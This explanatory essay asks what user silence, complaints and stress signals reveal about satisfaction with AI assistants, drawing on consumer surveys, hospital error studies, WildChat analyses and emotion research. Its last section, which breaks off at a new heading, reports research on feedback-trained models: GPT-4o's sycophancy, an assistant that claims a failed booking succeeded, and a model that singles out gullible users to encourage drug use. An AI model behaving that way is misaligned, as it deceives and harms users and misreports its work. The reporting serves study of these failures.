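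Compliance is the most convincing evidence of satisfaction when it takes effort and the person has good alternatives. If someone tries two assistants for a month, free to leave either at any time, and then pays for one with her own money, she probably prefers it. An automatic renewal is much weaker evidence because she may have forgotten about it. Daily use of software that her employer chose is also much weaker evidence.

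The office worker's old Accept button could have given the company fairly good evidence of her satisfaction, because she could see each proposed edit and block it with one click. If she had rejected one edit in ten, mostly bad ones, the company could have put some trust in her acceptance of the other nine. Since the update, she complies mainly by coming back to work each morning, which shows only that she prefers using the assistant to whatever she thinks would happen if she refused.

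## What complaints and their absence show

People rarely complain about something they like, so a complaint is better evidence of what someone thinks than a click on Accept, and it often identifies the fault too. The number of complaints is much harder to interpret. The hypothetical products A and B got the same number, although A had far more unhappy users.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a country lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or speak up in the hope of improving things, which he called voice. Voice can range "from faint grumbling to violent protest" (quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*). Loyalty can affect the choice, because people attached to an organisation are more likely to stay and argue.

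Hirschman at first thought exit generally involved no sacrifice unless the person felt loyal, whereas voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. This fits a free chatbot well, since a user who gets a bad answer can close the window in a second but might need ten minutes to write to the company. It doesn't fit the office worker, whose employer chose the assistant. Some people can neither leave nor speak up, which Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* calls a sign of oppression. The prisoners who depend on their prison's tablets come close to this situation.

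Exit and resignation both reduce complaints, but only exit also reduces the number of users, which the company can see. When unhappy users stay and stop complaining, only the complaints fall. Loyalty also makes complaints easy to misread, because a customer who writes three angry pages about an update may badly want to keep using the product.

In a later article, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman called exit and voice the two main "activist reactions" to discontent, but many discontented people neither leave nor complain.

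### How few problems become complaints

*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) reports an early 1975 telephone survey of 2,419 people in 34 cities about 34 kinds of products and services their households had recently bought. About one purchase in five had a problem other than its price. Including problems with price, people described 8,063 problems. They did nothing about 60.3 percent of them and complained only to the seller about 30.7 percent. For another 6.4 percent, they only switched to another brand or seller or stopped buying the product.

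Prices were rising fast that year, and few shoppers complain to a shop about inflation. When problems that were only about price are excluded, people complained about 42.3 percent of the rest. The figure also depends on how the interviewers found the problems. About half of the remaining problems came up only when interviewers asked people who were happy with a purchase how it could have been better. People had complained about 32.5 percent of these, compared with 52.0 percent of the problems with purchases they rated unsatisfactory or somewhat unsatisfactory. The 52.0 percent figure is closest to the voice rate as defined here, since it covers people who said they were dissatisfied.

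*Complaint as a Problem Solving Mechanism* (1978) objects that the interviewers came from an activist consumer group, had little training, and seem to have magnified very minor defects by probing for them. If so, the 42.3 percent figure underestimates how often people complain about problems that matter to them. But the objection applies less to the 52.0 percent figure, and even in that group, people made no complaint about nearly half of their problems.

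Because the interviewers asked about problems directly, Best and Andreasen could measure separately how often people noticed a problem and the voice rate, which a company's complaint log shows only multiplied together. They grouped households by income, education and occupation. For problems other than price, the highest and lowest groups compare as follows:

| Household status | Noticed problems per 1,000 purchases | Share that led to a complaint | Complaints per 1,000 purchases |
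|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 158 | 38.4% | 60.7 |
| Highest | 216 | 45.8% | 98.9 |

Best and Andreasen think poorer households probably get worse goods than wealthier ones, because they are likely to buy cheaper products with more defects. The researchers didn't inspect any goods, so this is a plausible guess. Wealthier households complain more, however, so a shop that counted complaints would conclude that its wealthiest customers were getting the worst goods. Best and Andreasen suggest that poorer households may expect shoddy goods and not see the shoddiness as a defect, or may feel powerless to protest. These explanations resemble adaptive preference and resignation, and they would reduce the number of problems people mention even to an interviewer.

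The voice rate varied even more between products. People complained about 72 percent of problems with dentures and hearing aids but only 14 percent of problems with cosmetics. They were more than twice as likely to complain about a faulty appliance repair as about a lawyer's work, perhaps because they didn't want to antagonise a professional. They also complained more about indisputable faults, such as breakages and wrong deliveries, than about matters of judgement. Design, for example, accounted for 11.6 percent of the problems they noticed but 6.4 percent of those they complained about. A software company will probably also hear about crashes sooner than about summaries that have become slightly worse.

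An absence of complaints can therefore be strong or weak evidence of satisfaction, depending on the product. Suppose 10 buyers are dissatisfied and each decides independently whether to complain. Dissatisfied cosmetics buyers complained about roughly 20 percent of problems, and at that rate there is an 11 percent chance that nobody complains. For hearing aids and dentures, the rate was about 81 percent, which lowers the chance to about one in 16 million. The 81 percent comes from only 21 problems, but even a much lower rate would make it very unlikely that all 10 dissatisfied buyers stayed silent.

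People also seem to complain more when they expect complaining to work. Complaints about indisputable faults ended satisfactorily 61.6 percent of the time, and complaints about matters of judgement 50.0 percent of the time. Buyers of expensive products who were paying over a long period complained about 59.0 percent of problems, compared with 48.4 percent for cash buyers. Someone who still owes money can threaten not to pay, though regular contact with the seller may also make complaining easier.

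### More errors in better-led hospital units

Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors, but she found the opposite, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper. Over six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reviewing charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, with more in units where staff thought better of their nurse manager and colleagues. The correlation between the error rate and the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both ranked the units in the same order.

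Edmondson checked whether the well-led units had sicker patients, but adjusting for this made the relationship slightly stronger. She concluded that staff in these units were probably more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

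The correlation between errors and coaching differed by how the errors were found, which supports her explanation. It was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports. For errors that chart review also found, it was 0.31, which could easily be chance. If the well-led units had simply made more mistakes, the two correlations should have been similar. With only eight units, though, the gap between them could also be chance. Psych Safety also notes Edmondson's caution that her data cannot separate errors made from errors detected.

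More reports don't always mean better reporting. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, a review of research on hospital safety, includes a study of 28 units in 20 hospitals where greater willingness to report went with fewer unintended events. An open unit may prevent enough errors by learning from its reports to offset the extra reporting. So a software company shouldn't assume that a rise in complaints is good news. It needs a check like the chart review, which finds faults without relying on reports.

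People can also stay quiet because they haven't noticed anything wrong. Edmondson's paper opens with a heart patient on a drip of lidocaine instead of heparin. Six health professionals were responsible for the patient's care before an evening nurse noticed the error, more than 24 hours after the patient arrived in the unit. A chatbot user can easily overlook a wrong date if trained staff can overlook the wrong drug for that long.

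### Failures that users don't mention

An invisible failure is an interaction that goes wrong without any overt sign from the user. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count such failures by reviewing a random sample of 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat. The conversations took place from April 2023 to May 2024, when the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They left out requests that the chatbot immediately refused and conversations that WildChat had labelled as explicit or as attempts to break the chatbot's rules.

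Three language models tagged each turn of a conversation with signals such as "factual error", "intent missed" or "user repeats request". Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

Potts and Sudhof report failures in 62,557 conversations. Of these, 12 percent were visible, meaning the user objected, corrected the chatbot or asked again. Another 79 percent were invisible, and 9 percent were mixed because the user reacted to some problems but not others. They say a company looking for overt signs would catch only the 12 percent. But 21 percent is a fairer figure, because the company would also notice something wrong in the mixed conversations, even if it missed some of their problems.

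These numbers depend on the models' judgement. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both worked from the tags, they agreed on 94 percent of the failure labels, but they could both be wrong if the tags were wrong. When assigning the tags themselves, the models agreed more about whether the user had corrected the chatbot than about whether the chatbot had made a factual error. Agreement was 0.70 for corrections and only 0.49 for factual errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

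The study also doesn't show why users were quiet. Its definition of an invisible failure covers cases where the user "did not catch it or react to it", so it groups users who never noticed an error with those who noticed and gave up. Many may not have noticed. In one common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. In another, the silent mismatch, it gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't mean. Some users may also have been content with an answer that the models judged inadequate.

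The most common pattern is the walkaway, in which the user stops writing although the models classified her goal as unmet. Her silence could mean exit or satisfaction, since satisfied users stop writing too. In 63 percent of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message, so she had no later turn to object in. Among conversations where the user sent more than one message, only 50 percent of the failures were invisible.

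Potts and Sudhof's figures suggest that single-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, though they deny this. Users reacted overtly in about 13,200 failed conversations, nearly all of which must have had a second message. If users reacted overtly in half of the longer conversations that failed, the other half would add about 13,200 invisible failures. That would leave about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, or nearly three quarters, in conversations where the user wrote once and left. The 79 percent figure therefore reflects how often people leave after a poor answer much more than how often they stay and keep quiet.

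Because chatbots have improved greatly since 2024, Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Failures fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of those that remained were still invisible. The fall is encouraging, although Opus 4.6 judged the answers, including its own, and might miss mistakes it was inclined to make. The invisibility shows very little, because the users who wrote the requests never saw the new answers and could not have complained about them.

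### Skilled users complain more

In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined whose failures are visible. They sampled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and had a language model rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot. Their main analysis covers the 20,969 conversations left after they excluded two unusual groups, one built around a viral prompt for generating images and the other from a gaming group chat.

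Failures appeared in 24 percent of the conversations with the least fluent users and 64 percent of those with the most fluent. For the least fluent, 85.6 percent of these failures were invisible and 12 percent visible. For the most fluent, 22.1 percent were invisible and 59 percent visible. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives the share of all conversations:

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
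|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 76% | 36% |
| Invisible failure | 21% | 14% |
| Visible failure | 3% | 38% |
| Mixed | Under 1% | 12% |

A company that counted only visible failures would think its product failed fluent users about 13 times as often as novices. The gap is less than threefold when invisible failures are included, and novices have more of those.

Fluent users probably have more failures because they attempt harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. When Potts and Sudhof controlled for complexity, conversation length and subject, greater fluency was associated with more success, but also still with more visible failures.

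However, the link between fluency and visible failures is partly circular. The model rated users as more fluent if they kept refining their requests, and as less fluent if they passively accepted answers. So pushing back counts toward a user's fluency rating and also makes a failure visible. A person who sends one question and leaves has little chance to look fluent or to object. The study shows that failures are much harder to see in some conversations than in others, but it doesn't show that teaching novices to use chatbots would make them speak up.

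### Whether complaining gets the problem fixed

In Best and Andreasen's survey, shoppers who complained about something other than price got a satisfactory result 56.5 percent of the time. When they went to a third party, such as a consumer office or a court, only about a third of the settled cases ended well, though people may have taken their hardest cases there. People who said nothing might have had less success than these shoppers if they had complained, since some may have kept quiet because their case was hopeless.

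The WildChat studies show that correcting a chatbot helps only sometimes. Potts and Sudhof describe a "partial recovery", in which someone identifies the error and the chatbot corrects part of it, and a "death spiral", in which the user keeps correcting the chatbot but gets much the same answer. About 30 percent of the conversations with a visible failure were also labelled as partial recoveries, while death spirals were rare in the sample as a whole. There is no label for a complete recovery, so the labels don't give a success rate comparable to the shoppers' 56.5 percent.

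Fluent users' conversations were disproportionately likely to contain both patterns. This makes sense, because a user who never corrects the chatbot can't find out whether a correction would have worked. Someone whose first three corrections lead to a death spiral has some reason to skip the fourth, as the workers interviewed for UXmatters eventually did. Their next conversation would then look better by this measure, even if the chatbot were no better.

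Correcting an answer also achieves less than getting the product changed. If a user tells a chatbot that it has misquoted a contract, the chatbot may fix that quotation and misquote the next contract an hour later. The office worker's Undo button has the same limitation. A company that sees users successfully correcting errors all day might conclude that its complaint channel works, when the users are making repairs that the company should have made unnecessary.

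### Complaints from a loud minority

A company that worries about silent users can overcorrect and let a few vocal ones decide what it does. Suppose 1,000 people get an update, 850 prefer it, and 30 of the rest write in every week demanding the old version. After a month, the company has 120 angry messages and perhaps no praise. Withdrawing the update would please those 30 people and annoy most of the others. Counting people instead of messages would help, but the company still wouldn't know what the other 970 think.

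Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's conversations are with highly fluent users and the rest are with the least fluent. Based on the fluency figures, the fluent 5 percent would produce about 41 percent of the visible failures but only about 4 percent of the invisible ones. If the company addressed the most common complaints first, it would spend much of its effort on the complex tasks of a few skilled people and fail to notice when novices' simpler requests went wrong.

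Complaints that reach third parties may be even less representative. Among the shoppers who complained, 10.6 percent of those with postgraduate education involved a third party, compared with 6.1 percent of those with a high-school education or less. Self-described radicals and liberals did so more often than conservatives. Only 90 households had used a third party, so these differences are uncertain, but they give a company or regulator reason to doubt that the letters it receives reflect what most users want.

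Complaints still deserve attention. Thirty users can be a poor sample of opinion and still be right that the update deletes their work. Unlike a complaint about taste, a complaint about a fault can be checked without knowing how many people agree. If one of the office worker's colleagues reports that the assistant dropped a clause while merging two drafts, an engineer can open both drafts and check. If the fault is confirmed, the company should search other users' files for it too, because people who lost a clause and didn't complain may not know it is missing.

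## What stress signals show

Complaint logs look the same for satisfied and resigned users, but resigned users may show more stress. The office worker who has given up on her old prompt might type more curtly, frown more at the screen, or have a faster pulse than a colleague who likes the update. If so, stress signals could distinguish the two when neither complains.

If the company reads 80 percent of product A's 600 content users and 50 percent of its 250 resigned users as calm, and the rest as strained, the calm group contains 480 content users and 125 resigned ones. A calm reading then raises the chance that a user is content rather than resigned from about 71 percent (600 out of 850) to about 79 percent (480 out of 605), though about one calm user in five is still resigned. This is a bigger gain than silence gave, because the likelihood ratio is now 1.6 instead of about 1.

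The 50 percent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Resigned users who read as calm | Chance that a calm user is content | Chance that a strained user is content |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 49% |
| 80% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 68% | 83% |

In the second row, the reading is useless. In the third, giving up makes people calmer, so a company that took calm as a good sign would be misled. To find out which row applies, the company needs another way to tell which of its users are resigned.

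Adding more signals helps less than it seems to. If a user's prompts and pulse both read as calm at the rates in the first row, the chance that she is content rises to 86 percent, assuming the two readings are independent within each group. They may not be, since a user who has stopped caring could read as calm on both.

### Sentiment in typed prompts

Companies already have their users' words, so text is the easiest place to look for strain. Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate prompts from 372 Google developers on a scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They left out the first prompt of each conversation because there was no earlier answer to react to. The model often wrongly rated pasted error messages as negative, so they added a second step to pick out the developer's own words and rate only those.

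The model detected praise or frustration in 8 percent of prompts and classified about 75 percent as neutral. The remaining 17 percent were opening prompts. Only about 0.2 percent of prompts were rated extremely negative.

To check the ratings, two of the researchers read the surrounding conversations and labelled 50 prompts from each category. The model's labels matched theirs 75 percent of the time overall, with 85 percent agreement on negative prompts, 75 percent on neutral ones and 69 percent on positive ones. If those rates apply to the labels the model gave, a quarter of the prompts it labelled neutral expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. That would be about 19 percent of all prompts, more than twice the share the model labelled positive or negative.

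This check compares the model with other readers, who could also be wrong about what a developer felt. Their instructions were to count a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction, but a resigned developer can also move on smoothly. A comparison with the developers' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be more convincing, but only 32 prompts had both a rating and a sentiment other than neutral. On those prompts, the ratings and sentiments agreed more often than chance.

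Nam and colleagues also found that developers whose prompts were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in who came back. Returning developers' sentiment clustered around neutral. Some were presumably content, and others may have had nothing better to use at work.

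A negative prompt is therefore fairly good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a neutral prompt is weak evidence of anything, because about nine in ten of the rated prompts were neutral. A developer might write "Now rename the file" because they liked the last answer or because they have stopped arguing about it.

### The frustration words in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, revealing a much cruder detector. According to PCWorld's *Claude Code is scanning your messages for curse words* (2026), one file checks every message a user submits against a list that includes "wtf", "horrible", "awful" and "this sucks". The check is simple pattern matching, like searching a document for a word.

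Developers who read the code found that a match makes the program log the message as negative but doesn't change how Claude responds. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed part of this in a reply to one of the developers. He said the list is one of the signals Anthropic uses to judge whether people are having a good experience, and that the results go on a dashboard.

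Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, told Scientific American (*WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*) that the old technique of pattern matching costs almost nothing, while having a language model read every message would be expensive. He saw the count as a measure of whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next.

Less is known about what happens to the record afterwards. Cherny didn't say in the reply how much the dashboard influences decisions, or whether anyone has compared the matches with what users felt. Anthropic didn't answer Scientific American's request for comment. The leaked code covered only Claude Code, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's web and desktop apps have a similar list.

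The list will flag some satisfied users and miss some frustrated ones. A developer who writes "clean up this horrible function" may be happy with Claude and annoyed only with the former colleague who wrote the code. The complaint "No, that still isn't what I asked for" matches nothing on the list. If such errors stay about as common from month to month, a sudden jump in swearing after a release is still a useful warning. A fall is harder to interpret, because people who have given up on getting a better answer have less reason to swear at the program.

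According to a developer Tangermann quotes, the leak also showed a version for Anthropic's own staff that asks employees who seem frustrated whether they would like to share the transcript. This is a more sensible use of a weak signal because employees can explain what annoyed them or say that nothing did, though it misses those who have gone quiet.

### Faces and voices

A camera could record a silent user scowling, but the scowl may not reveal her feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on how people move their faces when they feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, and on how well observers can infer those feelings. The studies covered adults from several cultures, infants, children and people born blind.

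People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But a scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people scowl most of the time and people who aren't angry rarely do. Barrett and colleagues call these conditions reliability and specificity, and conclude that facial movements are too weak on both to diagnose an emotion. People express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even within one situation, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion.

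An employer who learns how one particular worker looks when she is annoyed could account for some of the differences between people, but not for the variation in how the same person expresses the same feeling. Resignation is also harder to look for than anger, because it isn't among the usual six emotions and has no agreed facial expression. A program trained on those six would probably have to label a resigned user as sad or neutral.

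The review covers faces, so its conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to voices. Detecting strain from a voice still requires evidence that strained people sound different often enough, and that other people seldom sound the same way. For example, someone may raise her voice at an assistant because she is angry or because she is speaking over a noisy kettle.

### Arousal and unpleasantness

Sensors on the body avoid the problem of interpreting expressions, but they don't reliably separate arousal (how activated a person is) from unpleasantness (how bad she feels). A fast pulse recorded by a smartwatch mainly indicates arousal. It could come from losing an unsaved report or from winning a game of chess.

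Low arousal is just as ambiguous. A user enjoying a quiet afternoon of editing and a user who has stopped caring what the assistant does to her documents may both have a slow pulse. A sensor could fairly easily tell an angry user from a content one, but the angry user is most likely to complain anyway.

Outward calm can be badly misleading, as the silent dogs in the helplessness experiments showed. A physiological measure might be more reliable than observation, and the hormone cortisol is the obvious candidate. The adrenal glands release it in response to stress, and researchers can measure it in saliva, blood or urine.

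### Cortisol under long-lasting stress

In *If It Goes Up, Must It Come Down?*, Miller, Chen and Zhou (2007) pooled 107 studies with 8,521 participants to find out what happens to cortisol when stress lasts. Some earlier research had found raised levels and some lowered ones. The people under stress included soldiers, victims of abuse, the bereaved, carers and the unemployed, and most studies compared them with people not under such stress.

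Timing explained much of the disagreement. The longer ago the stress had started, the less cortisol people produced over a day. A tenfold increase in time since onset, say from three months to thirty, went with a drop of 0.80 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.80 large. Miller and colleagues suggest that cortisol rises at first and later falls below normal. A normal reading could therefore come from someone who has never been under much stress, or from someone whose cortisol is falling after years of it.

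However, people who have given up don't necessarily have low cortisol. When the source of stress was still present, daily output was 0.54 standard deviations above that of the comparison groups. Daily output was also higher, by 0.43, when people couldn't control the stress. Among people facing the same difficulty, those who reported more distress produced more cortisol. If anything, these results suggest that a person who still has to live with something she hates and can't change would have raised cortisol.

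Cortisol readings also depend on the time of day. Under uncontrollable stress, cortisol was slightly lower than normal in the morning and higher in the afternoon and evening. An employer who tested such workers only in the morning might therefore conclude that they were a little calmer than average.

Most of the studies measured each person at only one stage, so the fall in cortisol over time compares different people rather than tracking individuals. More than 60 percent of the studies concerned war, abuse or assault, which are far more severe than a software problem such as a missing Accept button. The analysis supports the modest claim that cortisol can be high, normal or low in people with serious troubles, so a low reading doesn't show that someone is content.

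### The withdrawn horses

Riding schools tend to value a horse that stands quietly. For *Towards an Ethological Animal Model of Depression?* (2012), Fureix, Jego and colleagues watched 59 horses in their boxes at three French riding schools, for half an hour each. Fourteen, or 24 percent, stood motionless at least once with eyes open, gaze fixed and neck stretched out level with their back. Fureix and colleagues call these horses withdrawn and think their state resembles human depression.

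The withdrawn horses were more likely to carry on as if nothing had happened when a person suddenly appeared at the door of the box. They also had less cortisol in their blood after a day's work (a median of 6 nanograms per millilitre, compared with 10.65 for the others). The horses that may have been worst off therefore looked the calmest on both measures.

This evidence is limited. All 14 withdrawn horses belonged to one breed, and 13 of them lived at the same school, so something else about that breed or school might explain the difference in cortisol. Horses also can't report whether they have given up. *Low plasma cortisol and fecal cortisol metabolite measures*, a later paper by Pawluski, Jego and colleagues (2017), notes that studies of long-lasting stress have variously found increases, decreases and no change in cortisol.

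Fureix and colleagues also tested the horses in a familiar arena with a strange object, a metal cage with long red ribbons. They report that the withdrawn horses reacted more emotionally. But 5 of the 14 withdrawn horses were among the most reactive quarter of all the horses, compared with 11 of the other 45, and that gap could easily be chance. If larger studies confirmed the difference, a change of situation would reveal something that watching a quiet horse in its box does not.

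The study offers some hope for better signals. A resting horse lowers and rounds its neck, closes its eyes at least partly and usually takes the weight off one leg. Someone who knows these signs can tell a resting horse from a withdrawn one, even though both stand still. A software company would need an equally specific sign of resignation in people at a keyboard, and neither a neutral prompt nor a slow pulse is specific enough.

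### People who are strained and content

Stress signals can make a satisfied user look dissatisfied, because people often seek out strain. Suppose a user has an oral exam in Spanish in three weeks and tells an assistant to correct every mistake and never switch to English. By the second evening she is sweating, frowning and typing "this is awful". She could stop whenever she liked, but she comes back the next day because the drills are working. Every stress signal would count against the assistant, even though she consented to the strain and is satisfied with the help.

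The stress may also have nothing to do with the assistant. Nam and colleagues note that a developer's personality and stress level affect how they write. Someone whose server has failed an hour before a deadline may swear at an assistant that is helping them well. Negative conversations in the Google study were also longer, averaging about ten turns compared with about four for neutral ones, which could mean that the assistant kept failing or that the problem was hard.

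With companion chatbots, which people use for emotional support, distress can even go together with liking the product. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, analysed 36,027 conversation turns from 52 people who used the companion app Replika in a 21-day controlled study. It coded what the users and the chatbot wrote, then compared the codes with the users' reports of their wellbeing and how much they liked the interactions.

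Users who expressed emotional distress, spoke badly of themselves or dwelt on negative thoughts tended to like the chatbot more. One likely reason is that people confide in a companion they like. Another is that unhappy people value a sympathetic listener most. Either way, a company that treated distress as dissatisfaction would misjudge its most attached users.

Their attachment doesn't show that they were doing well, either. Preference didn't correlate with wellbeing in the thesis, and a largely different set of distress markers went with worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness. With 28 behaviour codes and only 52 people, some of these links may be due to chance. But the pattern fits the distinction between preference and welfare, since users could judge how much they liked a conversation more easily than how three weeks of such conversations affected them.

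Distress is still worth noticing for the user's sake. The thesis also evaluated 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis, using criteria based on OpenAI's rules for its models. The evaluation reliably flagged the worst failures but often missed less acute distress that was building up. A chatbot that notices such distress can offer help without deciding whether the user is satisfied.

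### The European ban and the privacy objection

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for consent, so an employer can't avoid it by having staff sign a form. Workers often can't safely refuse to sign, so a signature might show only acquiescence.

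The Act's preamble also gives a scientific reason, which is that emotion inference has limited reliability, lacks specificity and is hard to generalise. This closely matches what Barrett and colleagues found about faces.

The ban applies only to work and education. It doesn't stop a company from reading the face of a customer at home, though the company still has to comply with other rules, including data-protection law. The Act also defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a list of swear words applied to typed messages probably falls outside the ban. Physical states such as pain or fatigue don't count as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover systems that detect when a lorry driver is falling asleep.

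Even an accurate stress signal would raise a privacy objection. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, told Scientific American that how a company uses a signal is a separate question from how simple the signal is. Information a company collects for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product in ways users neither expect nor agree to. A company might start counting swear words to check its software releases and later use the counts to profile difficult customers.

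A company has a fair reason to track total stress signals across all users, because some people struggle and won't say so. A total can show that frustration doubled after a release without any record of who swore. Picking out individual resigned users requires watching each person closely, which is the most intrusive use of these signals and the one where they are weakest.

Monitoring can also distort the signals it collects. If a junior clerk who is up for promotion learns that her manager can see her stress score, she has a reason to type politely and keep her face still. The more she fears the manager, the harder she will try to look calm, so calm readings would become more common among the people who least dare to object.

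## What happens when an AI system is trained on these signals

If a company misreads its users' silence and then trains a model on it, the mistake affects both the company's understanding of its users and the product itself.

### Two ways to reduce complaints

As with products A and B, the complaint rate is the share of users who are dissatisfied, *d*, times the voice rate, *v*:

complaints = *d* × *v*

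If 20 percent of users are dissatisfied and half of them say so, 10 percent complain. Halving either number cuts complaints to 5 percent.

| | Dissatisfied (*d*) | Voice rate (*v*) | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Half of the dissatisfied users become satisfied | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Half of the complainers go quiet | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| More users are dissatisfied, but few say so | 30% | 10% | 3% |

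A model rewarded only for fewer complaints gets the same reward whether it satisfies people or discourages them from objecting. The case in the last row is the worst for users and gets the highest reward.

Training can teach an assistant to reduce complaints without improving its work, even if nobody intends this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many responses, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. An assistant that can't reliably merge two contracts may need a lot of training to learn how, but it can already write a warm apology. If apologies reduce complaints, training can reinforce them right away.

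Real improvements also increase reward, because they prevent complaints even from users who always complain when dissatisfied. But the increase is smaller when dissatisfied users complain less often. Satisfying ten dissatisfied users removes about five complaints if half of such users complain, but only about one if a tenth do.

The voice rate can fall in quite ordinary ways:

- **Confident wrong answers.** The office worker suspects that a clause is missing, but the assistant assures her that the contract is complete, so she assumes she misremembered. If she had never suspected anything, she wouldn't be dissatisfied at all. In that case *d* would fall instead of *v*, and she would still be missing the clause.
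- **Soothing replies.** The assistant tells her how frustrating this must be and thanks her for her patience. She feels rude complaining again, although it has fixed nothing.
- **Corrections that the assistant acknowledges but doesn't carry out.** It promises to ask before saving, then saves the next file without asking. After the fourth promise, she stops correcting it.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence on how often corrections fail. They used a scoring model to compare chatbot answers that users had objected to with the chatbot's next answers. Even when the scoring model was given the objection, it rated the later answer higher only 58 percent of the time. These were older chatbots, and the model's scores may not match the user's judgment, but a person whose objections often fail to bring a better answer has some reason to stop objecting.

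### OpenAI's thumbs-up signal

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (pleasing people through flattery or agreement). It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

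OpenAI's tests before the release, including the trial with users, mostly looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night before withdrawing the update.

User feedback therefore probably helped both cause the problem and reveal it. Users noticed the problem partly because flattery is easy to spot. An update that made users less willing to object would also reduce the feedback that could reveal it.

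The GPT‑4o case shows that training on approval can make answers worse in ways that the approval ratings don't reveal. It doesn't show a falling voice rate, because the flattered users may well have been satisfied. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal. Its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

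### Simulated users and a failed booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues investigated what a model might learn if trained only on user ratings. They simulated the users with language models, partly because exposing real people to such training could be unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, the users rated it, and training made the highly rated responses more likely.

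In one scenario, a simulated user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveller would give a thumbs-up well before discovering the lie at the airport.

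In another scenario, people told the assistant about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most of the simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2 percent of users were "gameable" in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else good advice. The gameable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which could have made them easy to identify. But the result held when Williams and colleagues removed those hints and kept other differences between the groups.

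The researchers noticed the lies because they could see the failed bookings. They used another language model to measure how often harmful behaviours occurred. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change, and on these tests the model trained with 2 percent gameable users did not differ from the original model.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead. That is harder to detect, because a user who decides against a trip has no failed booking to complain about.

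This study shows that training can lead a model to identify a small group of users who reward harmful answers, and that a company looking only at averages would miss the problem. It can't show how many real people would rate a chatbot highly for encouraging them to take drugs, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose what they would reward.

### Meta's heart reactions

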